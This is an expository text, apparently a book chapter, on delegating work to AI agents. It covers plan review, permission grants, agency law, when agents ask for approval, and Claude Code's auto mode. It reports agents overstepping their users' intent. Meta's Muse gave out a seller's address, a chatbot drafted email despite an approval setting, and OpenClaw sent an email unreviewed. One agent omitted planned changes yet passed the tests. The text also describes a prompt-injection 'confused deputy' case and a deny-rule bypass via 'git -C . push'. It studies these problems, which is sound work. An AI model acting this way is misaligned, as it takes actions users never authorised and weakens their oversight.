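Even experienced programmers sometimes approve an agent's plan without reading it closely. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten people who build software described how they review agents' plans. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed straight through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Their reasons were often sensible, since they could inspect the code afterwards or reverse the change. A traveller who skims an agent's plan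 to change a flight may not be able to undo it.

Waypoint tries to direct the user's attention to the parts of a plan that need it. It marks the agent's assumptions and decisions, lets the user comment on each one, and includes a checklist for the finished work. A Lisbon plan in this style would list a Saturday return flight next to the assumption that the user would rather lose a night than change hotels.

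Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode in Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reviewing and revising took 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. The developers made 83 separate comments and requests with Waypoint and 54 with the ordinary modes. They felt more in control with Waypoint but did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code.

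Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision, and every result passed the tests for the required features. The agents also met 31 of the 33 requirements that developers had added while reviewing with Waypoint, and 11 of the 18 they had added with the ordinary modes. The two sets of requirements were different, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that a plan's format can affect whether an agent follows it. One agent using an ordinary plan passed every test despite leaving out the web and mobile changes it had planned.

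### Whether a text box is enough

Perhaps none of this is necessary. Menus and icons became standard because computers accepted only a few commands and people needed help to find them. A language model can interpret requests that people already know how to make. Plain language has conventions for asking, correcting and adding detail, which people learn in childhood. A traveller can add "don't write to the client" to a request even if the interface has no box for it, and a good agent can ask about anything missing. On this view, a standard form for delegation would be a step back towards the command languages that Shneiderman wanted to get rid of.

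Some evidence supports this view. In a study by Dizon and colleagues, an assistant saved students clicks. Some results from an experiment by Shome and colleagues also favour the text box. They watched 31 people in the United States use either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another commercial agent. None had used an agent before, and each spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, chosen from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most managed reasonably well. Average usability scores ranged from 69 to 91 out of 100 across tasks and agents, which the researchers describe as mostly good to excellent. One participant expected to have to supply material for the slides and was delighted when the agent found it.

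Anyone could type a request, but many participants weren't sure what to put in it. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling", because people hesitated to send a request that might set off a lot of unwanted work. Some typed only the first step, meaning to continue from there, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Others wrote long, detailed requests because they thought everything depended on getting the first one right.

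The holiday task is similar to the Lisbon example. Many participants wanted to choose flights themselves, because their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times depended on one another and were hard to put into words. One participant said of details that are obvious to a person, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool.

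The participants were beginners using products from 2025, and 14 of the 31 ran into at least one technical error. Practice and better agents have probably made some of their hesitation unnecessary, and novelty may have raised the usability scores. The agent's failure to ask about beds is harder to dismiss, because no agent, however capable, can deduce such a preference. It has to ask, remember an earlier answer, or show the user its choice before booking.

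Supporters of the text box are right that people can delegate without a new vocabulary, but people also rely on shared customs when they delegate. A good travel agent, for example, asks about the budget before searching. Users can't yet count on an AI agent to do the same, so they have to guess which details it will ask for, which it will assume and which it will miss.

The text box therefore explains some of the scarcity of conventions, but not much. It let companies release agents without first designing a way to brief them, and Operator's opening screen was little more than a text box and some example tasks. But the makers of coding agents soon added plan modes and instruction files, which suggests that they didn't consider free text sufficient. The text box probably delayed conventions for stating a task. It is a less convincing explanation for the lack of conventions for following or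 reversing an agent's work, since nobody could have expected a text box to provide those.

A text box also makes every request look alike. On an ordinary screen, a delete button can be red and set apart from the others, but "find this post" and "delete this post" look much the same in a chat. Dizon and colleagues expected people to use the assistant less for riskier operations, but found no statistically significant differences between operations. Students with an assistant sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for both looking something up and deleting something, 0.35 for creating a record and 0.25 for changing one. About half the variation in use came from differences between people, some of whom hardly used the assistant even when told to rely on it.

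Dizon and colleagues consider the result on risk inconclusive, because a count of messages can't show whether someone worded a deletion more carefully. The students were also working in a system built for the experiment, where a mistaken deletion presumably had no consequences for them. Even so, the researchers advise designers not to count on users to avoid delegating risky actions, and to make an assistant's safeguards at least as strong as those on the ordinary screens.

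## Setting what an agent may do

Even a complete request for the Lisbon trip doesn't specify what the agent can access. To move the bookings, it has to get into the user's airline and hotel accounts and pay with a card. The same access would let it cancel the trip, upgrade the seat or look up where the user stayed last spring. Users therefore give the agent authority along with the task, often just by signing in to an account.

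### The parts of a grant

A grant of authority has at least six parts. For the Lisbon trip, the user might write them like this:

| Part | Lisbon trip |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Change the dates of my flights and hotel stay. Don't cancel either or book anything new |
| Data and accounts | Those two bookings, and my calendar for both weeks, to read only |
| Spending limit | €150 in total, including fees, on the card I used before |
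| Duration | Until both bookings have moved, or 6 p.m. on Friday at the latest |
| Other agents | You may give the airline's own assistant the booking reference and new dates, and nothing else |
| Withdrawal | I can end this from my phone at any time, and you then make no further changes |

Small differences in the wording of a permission can change what the agent may do. A limit of €150 per payment would let the agent spend €300, because there are two bookings. Without an end date, the agent could still use the card after the trip had moved. Withdrawing the permission stops the next payment but doesn't bring back the old seat. Permission to change the hotel dates also covers cutting the stay to three nights, so the user still has to explain what to do within the limits.

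Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation includes transferring authority. In their definition, besides splitting up a job and handing out the pieces, the delegator has to transfer responsibility, set roles and limits, and have some basis for trust.

In their framework, permissions depend on the task. An agent could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. If a mistake would be serious, the agent would get access only when needed and only for that task, perhaps after a person had approved it. Agents with a poor record would face caps on the value of their transactions. An agent that delegated part of a job would pass on only the access needed for that part, so a hotel-booking agent would get access to the Lisbon hotel reservation but not the airline account. A further permission would control which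 rights an agent could pass on. If an agent started behaving suspiciously, the system would cancel access along the whole delegation chain.

Long chains of agents also make it hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything later agents do or stop and get new authority from the person who started the task.

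The paper is a proposal, with no working system or tests on users. Much of it assumes a market in which agents bid for work, build up reputations and sign contracts that software enforces. The researchers acknowledge that for short, low-risk tasks, these arrangements could cost more than the task is worth. Its proposals that access should expire with the job and shrink each time an agent passes it on don't require such a market. They apply "least privilege", an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access it needs.

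### Allow, ask and deny

Coding agents already have detailed permission systems. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule in Claude Code lets the agent use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it stop for approval, and a deny rule blocks the tool. A rule can cover a whole tool or only some uses of it, so a programmer could allow commands that begin with "npm test", which runs a project's tests, and deny those that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server.

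Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. More specific rules get no priority, so if a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, a programmer can't make an exception by allowing the one that lists files. In Miller's network prototype, by contrast, commanders put their more specific rules first. Anthropic's order is less flexible, but nobody can weaken a ban by adding an allow rule.

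Claude Code itself enforces these rules regardless of the language model's output, so they are stronger than standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic says deny rules apply in every permission mode, including one that skips the usual approval requests.

However, the rules match the wording of a command, not its effect. A rule against "git push" misses "git -C . push", which does the same thing. A rule against reading a file doesn't stop a script that opens the file indirectly. For a firmer limit, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files and websites a command can reach. Slides from UT Austin treat what an agent can access and when it must ask for permission as separate matters.

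Claude Code's permission rules cover some parts of a grant better than others. They are most detailed for actions and files, and they can also block particular kinds of helper agent. Users can remove a permission while the agent is working, and the change applies from its next use of a tool. How long a permission lasts is less consistent. If a programmer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, that permission usually carries over to later sessions on the project, but permission to edit files ends with the session. The rules are least suited to spending limits. They can match an exact value or a pattern of characters but can't test whether a payment exceeds €150, so a developer would have to write a separate program for that.

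Users can't rely on other products to work the same way. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under its "Needs approval" setting. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder, although new sessions started without that access. They couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which used Gmail freely.

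The companies may have changed these products since. But two of the findings concern basic expectations, that "approval" means the agent will ask and that users can take back permissions they have given. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

### Access and intention

In September 2026, a Facebook user let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale of an item. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out the seller's home address and arranged a pickup. The seller didn't realise that anybody was coming. When Meta began investigating, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority it already had.

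A buyer who collects something in person eventually needs the seller's address, so banning Muse from ever sharing it would have made the agent much less useful. The seller presumably wanted to be told before Muse shared it, but a setting that only turns access to the address on or off doesn't provide that option.

Email raises the same problem for the Lisbon trip. Permission to send messages lets the agent ask the hotel about a late check-in, but it also lets the agent write to the client, which the user wanted to avoid. The user could limit the agent to the hotel's address, but the agent might still tell the hotel about the client's change of plans. Narrower rules reduce the difference between what the agent can do and what the user meant to allow, but they can't remove it while the agent decides what to write.

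Other people can exploit this difference. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the "confused deputy" problem, in which somebody tricks a program into misusing access it legitimately holds. For example, a stranger could put text on a web page telling the agent to forward the user's booking details, which the agent has permission to access.

Many programmers already consider the purpose of a request as well as its type. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who used agents in software work and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 98.1% were more likely to grant access if it was read-only, and 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. But 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, whatever the task, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information.

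Survey respondents may be less strict in practice than in these answers, since 20.6% also said they approved requests by default. They may also be overconfident, since 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

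### How people set limits in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permission rules with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day that included a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond those tasks.

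One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model referred to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group that had the model's help. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about an extra action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included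 the time spent setting them.

Not every approval was a mistake, since someone who agrees to $12 of travel insurance may be extending the task. Participants in the simulation also weren't spending their own money. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan added people to the rule-setting group after the initial assignment.

Even so, the categories were clearly too broad for firm decisions. A rule never to spend money would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, while allowing all spending would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. But breadth doesn't fully explain why participants avoided firm rules. Only 10 of 35 chose "never" for reading private information, although that rule wouldn't have blocked any of the day's tasks. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule. Permission for a single task, with an amount and a purpose, might be easier to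 decide on, though Yan didn't test this.

### Levels of autonomy

A product could also offer one setting for how independently the agent works. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. Applied to the Lisbon trip, they would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | How the trip gets moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the changes and calls on the agent for help, such as comparing fares |
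| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks for the user's preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices and asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

This resembles Sheridan and Verplank's scale but describes a whole working relationship instead of one decision. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose, regardless of what the agent can do.

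They also propose certificates, issued by an independent body, that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, testers would let it work alone, then add increasing help from a user until it succeeded. This test fits awkwardly with their definition, because an agent that could do every task unaided would be rated level 5 even if its developers had designed it to ask before acting. The test seems to measure how much help an agent needs more than how much control it gives its user.

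Level numbers can also mislead people who know a different scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's role. In that scale, level 2 is a consultant and level 3 is a collaborator. Feng and colleagues describe the user's role instead, so their level 2 is a collaborator and their level 3 is a consultant.

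As with Sheridan and Verplank's levels, a user may want a different setting for each part of a job. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) lets the same agent have different levels for different tasks. It also separates four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into parts, starting it, and changing how people and agents work together. For example, an agent might be allowed to divide up the Lisbon job but not to start rearranging other trips.

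Users can't tell from an agent's autonomy level how much damage it could do. Two agents might both work at level 4, one limited to €150 and two bookings, the other with access to the user's whole bank account. Feng and colleagues partly recognise this by separating autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs unattended all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. Spending limits, duration and the right to involve other agents need their own settings.

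### Terms from agency law

Courts have long had to decide when the actions of one person, the agent, legally bind another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarises the American rules, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, so these rules don't apply directly to AI agents. But they include separate names for several things that permission systems don't distinguish.

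In law, an agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. That can be much less than the agent is able to do. An assistant with keys to the office has no authority to sell the furniture. Actual authority also covers unstated steps that a job requires, such as paying the normal fee to change a flight. It is the closest legal term to what a user meant, and the idea carries over well to AI agents. But ordinary code can't enforce it, because somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

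An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal. If a company introduces someone as its buyer, a supplier may be able to hold it to an order that the company had secretly told the buyer not to place. Similarly, a hotel that receives a booking request from a user's own account can't see that the user told the agent not to book anything new.

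*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes replacing appearances with proof that outsiders can check automatically. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes one form of proof, a digital credential that the owner issues to a particular agent for certain permissions. It expires automatically after a set period, and the owner can cancel it early. With such a credential, the hotel could see how long the Lisbon grant lasts and whether it has been withdrawn.

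In law, a principal can generally revoke, or withdraw, an agent's actual authority at any time by telling the agent, but apparent authority can last until outsiders have reason to know it has ended. Users of AI agents similarly need to stop the agent and make sure that businesses such as airlines and hotels stop accepting its requests, but a button in the agent's app may only stop the agent.

Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, which makes it binding as if the principal had authorised it in advance. The principal normally has to know the important facts. If a summary of the new dates leaves out that the stay is shorter, a user who replies "fine" hasn't knowingly accepted the shorter stay. Ratification also applies only to one past act and doesn't authorise the next. Designers could find that distinction useful, and Salerno and colleagues similarly warn against treating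 repeated approvals as stable preferences.

A human agent may appoint a sub-agent only with authority to do so, and remains responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. The requirement for authority is easy to turn into a permission. Responsibility is harder to carry over, because an AI agent can't compensate the user if a second agent spends the user's money on the wrong hotel. The user would have to seek compensation from one of the companies involved, and may not know which one supplied the agent that made the mistake.

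## Deciding when an agent should act, ask or wait

An agent moving the Lisbon trip may have permission to accept a shorter hotel stay, but it still has to decide whether to accept it, ask the user first or leave the bookings alone. Stopping to ask is called escalation. The Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected include complaints about agents that ask too seldom (under-escalation) and agents that ask too often (over-escalation).

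### Horvitz's rule

A rule for deciding whether an agent should act, ask or wait has existed since 1999. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* illustrated it with LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and could prepare a calendar appointment from it. LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user wanted an appointment. Based on that estimate, it prepared one, asked the user, or did nothing.

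The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

expected value of acting = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The same formula works for asking and for doing nothing. These illustrative values could describe the shorter hotel stay:

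| Option | If the user wants it | If not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −90 | 100p − 90 |
| Ask | +8 | −2 | 10p − 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the user wants the action, asking is worth two points less than acting because answering takes time. Asking is better than doing nothing when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking only when p is above 88/90, or about 0.98. At p = 0.7, the agent would lose 20 points on average by acting and gain 5 by asking.

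Now suppose the user can easily undo the change, so that an unwanted action loses 10 points instead of 90. The expected value of acting becomes 20p − 10, and the agent should act whenever p is above 0.8. It can ask less often even though it is no better at guessing what the user wants.

The thresholds also depend on how busy the user is. If a busy user means each question subtracts three more points, the agent should ask only when p is between 0.5 and about 0.94, and act when it is higher. If actions are also easy to undo, asking is never the best option, and the agent should act when p is above 0.5 and otherwise do nothing.

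Horvitz expected the values to change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed, because they lose more if the program fails to help. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds themselves, as users of Maes's agents could, but Horvitz pointed out that any threshold implies a judgement about how much harm an unwanted action does compared with a failure to help.

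LookOut could also do part of a task. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An agent rescheduling a trip could similarly reserve a seat without paying, if the airline allows it, and then ask about the hotel.

### Where the rule breaks

LookOut offered one kind of help, and when it guessed wrong, the user got an unwanted calendar window. A general agent has to estimate p for actions it may never have taken for that user, and a threshold of 0.98 leaves little room for error. Suppose an agent puts p at 0.99 for a group of actions, but users want only 90% of them. Acting gains nothing on average, while asking would have been worth 7 points. If the actions are easy to undo, the same overconfidence does no harm, because acting is worth 8 points, more than asking.

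The agent doesn't know how bad each outcome would be for the user either, such as how much they would mind losing a night in Lisbon. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model make the estimates it needs while deciding whether to ask. The model considers the answers a user might give to a question, works out how much each would improve its choice, and subtracts a penalty for asking. A question that couldn't change the choice is worth nothing, however unsure the model is. This method has the advantage of taking account of what is at stake, unlike a rule to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level.

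In one test, the model received a user's flight choices from five earlier rounds and had to predict which of three new flights the user would choose. It could ask questions first. Across this and three other kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But Dong and colleagues set the rewards and penalties themselves, for example by making a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal.

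*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method for eight language models doing customer-service tasks with simulated users, and it did less well. Agents using it demanded slightly more of users' attention than agents that could ask freely, and scored 47.4 out of 100 on the tasks, compared with 49.4. The result suggests that a sound formula can't make up for poor estimates, although an adaptation isn't a fair test of the original method.

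Attention causes a further problem, because the rule considers one question at a time. A user who has just answered nine questions has less patience for the tenth. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this burden by charging each question between one and three points:

cost = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read, out of 20, and v is how much it is worth asking, out of 10. A language model supplied both scores. If an agent asks the Lisbon user for a booking reference it could have looked up, r might be 18 and v might be 1, which gives a cost of 2.0. If it asks whether the user would accept three nights, r might again be 18 but v might be 9, which lowers the cost to 1.2.

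Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of the cost's predictive power came from v. The number of words in the questions predicted their judgements barely better than chance, so people seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones.

The researchers then limited agents to one, two or three questions per task. These limits reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively, and the agents kept between 86% and 94% of their score. However, agents that never asked already scored fairly well, and the limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Simply telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by 16%.

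Models also differed greatly in how much they gained by asking questions. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A limit that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, which makes it hard to set a standard limit.

### Approval prompts

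Most products have avoided these estimates by using approval prompts, which show the user one action the agent is about to take and wait for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's original settings required approval for every file change and every shell command. The agent therefore asked about these actions regardless of whether p was 0.5 or 0.999.

People approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the share at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put it at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most commands are harmless. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly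 dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as the prompts add up. Fatigue can't explain all the approvals, though, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, since they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own files, but the decline is still a bad sign for any design that constantly asks for approval.

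Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of the individual actions. Users may reject a plan only because they want to change it, and the programmers Felder and colleagues interviewed often skimmed plans. Even so, a plan gives the user something to decide, while the answer to most approval prompts is obvious.

Many users turn permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% had told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions.

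Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten. Letting the agent work and stepping in when needed works best for somebody who is watching and can reverse a mistake.

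Claude Code also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. The counts don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

### What replaced some of the prompts

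In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software answers most of the permission prompts. It automatically allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can usually review and reverse. A language model acting as a classifier decides whether to allow the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

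If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job without asking the user, an option that Horvitz's rule didn't include. It goes back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Those 52 cases are a small sample, but they are more realistic than planted commands. Anthropic makes the product and has an interest in these results, though it also says auto mode may be a step backwards for people who do check every action.

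In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In Horvitz's terms, the classifier accounted for the harm of a wrong action but set p too high.

### Delegation regret

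People who agree to a task have not necessarily agreed to each action in it, and they may object to an action even when it goes well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this "delegation regret": the user wouldn't have authorised what the agent did, even though they don't think it made a mistake.

Twenty computer-science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five assigned everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The tasks used invented files and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

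| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check the files for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students objected to this in their written comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for somebody to review the text. The instruction and the objection are consistent, because the student was sure about wanting to send an email but couldn't yet be sure about wanting to send that one. An agent will get a much higher value of p if it estimates p for "send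 an email" than if it estimates p for the actual message.

Students felt little need for the agent to ask before recommending a file for an assignment, even though the wrong file could have lowered a student's grade. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the need to ask depended on whether an action was irreversible and reached another person. Students could check the recommended file, but the agent had already sent the email. The study can't separate the effects of these two features, and all the students did the tasks in the same order. They also rated the email as the least successful task, so some of their unhappiness may have been about the email itself.

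Students also regretted some actions that didn't reach other people. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without being asked. Few people would want an approval prompt for that, and a line in the agent's reply mentioning the file would probably have been enough.

### When interruptions cost least

If an agent has to ask, it can at least choose a good moment. Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, had 50 people do short tasks such as adding numbers or answering questions about a passage. Half were interrupted during a task to deal with a news summary or a decision about shares, and the others were given the same extra work between tasks. Interrupting people during a task made them take 3% to 27% longer on the main tasks, make twice as many errors and feel 31% to 106% more annoyed than interrupting them between tasks.

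Interruptions can also be less disruptive when they come at breaks within a task. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, predicted when people's mental workload would be lowest. Interruptions at those moments annoyed people less, and they got back to work sooner.

Recent studies of programmers also suggest that breaks between tasks are the best time for an assistant to offer help. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professionals for five days as an assistant offered to improve their code. The programmers took up 52% of the offers that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history, and dismissed 62% of those that came after they had turned down an edit. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that breaks between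 tasks were the best moments overall, but programmers ignored about half of the offers that came when they finished a block of code. Many of the small endings that a computer can easily detect don't feel like breaks to the person working.

These studies are mostly about messages that could wait, but an agent may be unable to continue until its question is answered, or may be carrying on under a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by removing a detail from an agent's instructions and supplying it later in the task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned a missing goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks, compared with 80% for agents with full instructions and 40% for those that never learned the goal. The figure was 50% when agents learned the goal after 30% of the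 work, and after 70% the information no longer helped.

Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway through the task. After that it didn't help or did harm, perhaps because agents had trouble fitting it into their earlier work. Some of the groups of tasks were very small, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the two kinds of information. For the Lisbon trip, the agent should find out about the client meeting before it looks for flights, but a question about the seat can wait until just before payment.

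The models in the study didn't time their questions well. When Gulati and colleagues let three of them ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models, whose timing may be better, have since replaced all three.

The best moment for the task may therefore be a bad one for the user. The agent can get around this by submitting its question early and working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the user can answer while it works. The agent can also withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The paper's model assumes that the agent knows its chances of finding the answer,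 which real agents would have to guess. But an agent doesn't need that estimate if it leaves the question for the user's next break, and this would suit most of the Lisbon job.

### Asking by category, by risk or in batches

An agent that asks by category always stops before certain kinds of action, such as payments or outgoing messages. Users can learn this rule and would know what to expect from a new product that followed it, and ordinary code can enforce it. The rule also fits the students' reaction to the email. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a programmer who came up with a similar rule on his own. He uses auto mode for all his own coding but turns it off when the agent reviews code on his behalf, and he checks each review himself.

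Rules based on categories of action ignore the size of each action. An agent that asks before every payment treats a €4 seat fee like a €400 ticket, and the people in Yan's study found it hard to set firm rules for broad categories. Asking based on estimated risk avoids this and produces far fewer prompts. But the user can't predict when the agent will ask, and when it doesn't ask, the user can't tell whether the action was safe or the classifier missed something.

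An agent can combine the two, using fixed categories for a few actions that are irreversible or reach other people and risk estimates for the rest. This needn't bring back approval fatigue. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where many mistakes are easy to reverse, so an agent that books travel would have to ask more often. Even so, it might ask only twice when moving the Lisbon trip, before paying the airline and before changing the hotel.

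Batching, or putting several questions in one message, interrupts the user once instead of several times. The finding that long questions weren't much more tiring offers mild support for batching, although Zhang and colleagues treat bundled questions as harder to read and didn't test batching separately. Batching works best at the start, when the agent can ask about the purpose of the trip and the budget together. Later questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, the agent needs to know whether the user will accept three nights or wants another hotel before it can usefully ask which flight home they prefer.

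Approvals are riskier to combine than questions. If one button approves the new flight, the shorter stay and a message to the client, a user looking at the fare may send the message without noticing.

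## Following work in progress, with one agent or many

Once an agent starts work, the user has to decide whether to watch it or do something else. When a computer is copying files, a progress bar makes that decision easy. It shows how much of the job is finished and roughly how long the rest will take, and its movement shows that the program hasn't frozen. People also know that copying rarely needs their help halfway through, so they can leave. In *The importance of percent-done progress indicators for computer-human interfaces* (1985), Brad Myers reported that people in an experiment preferred having a progress bar. He also tried to show that it made them mind unpredictable waits less, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

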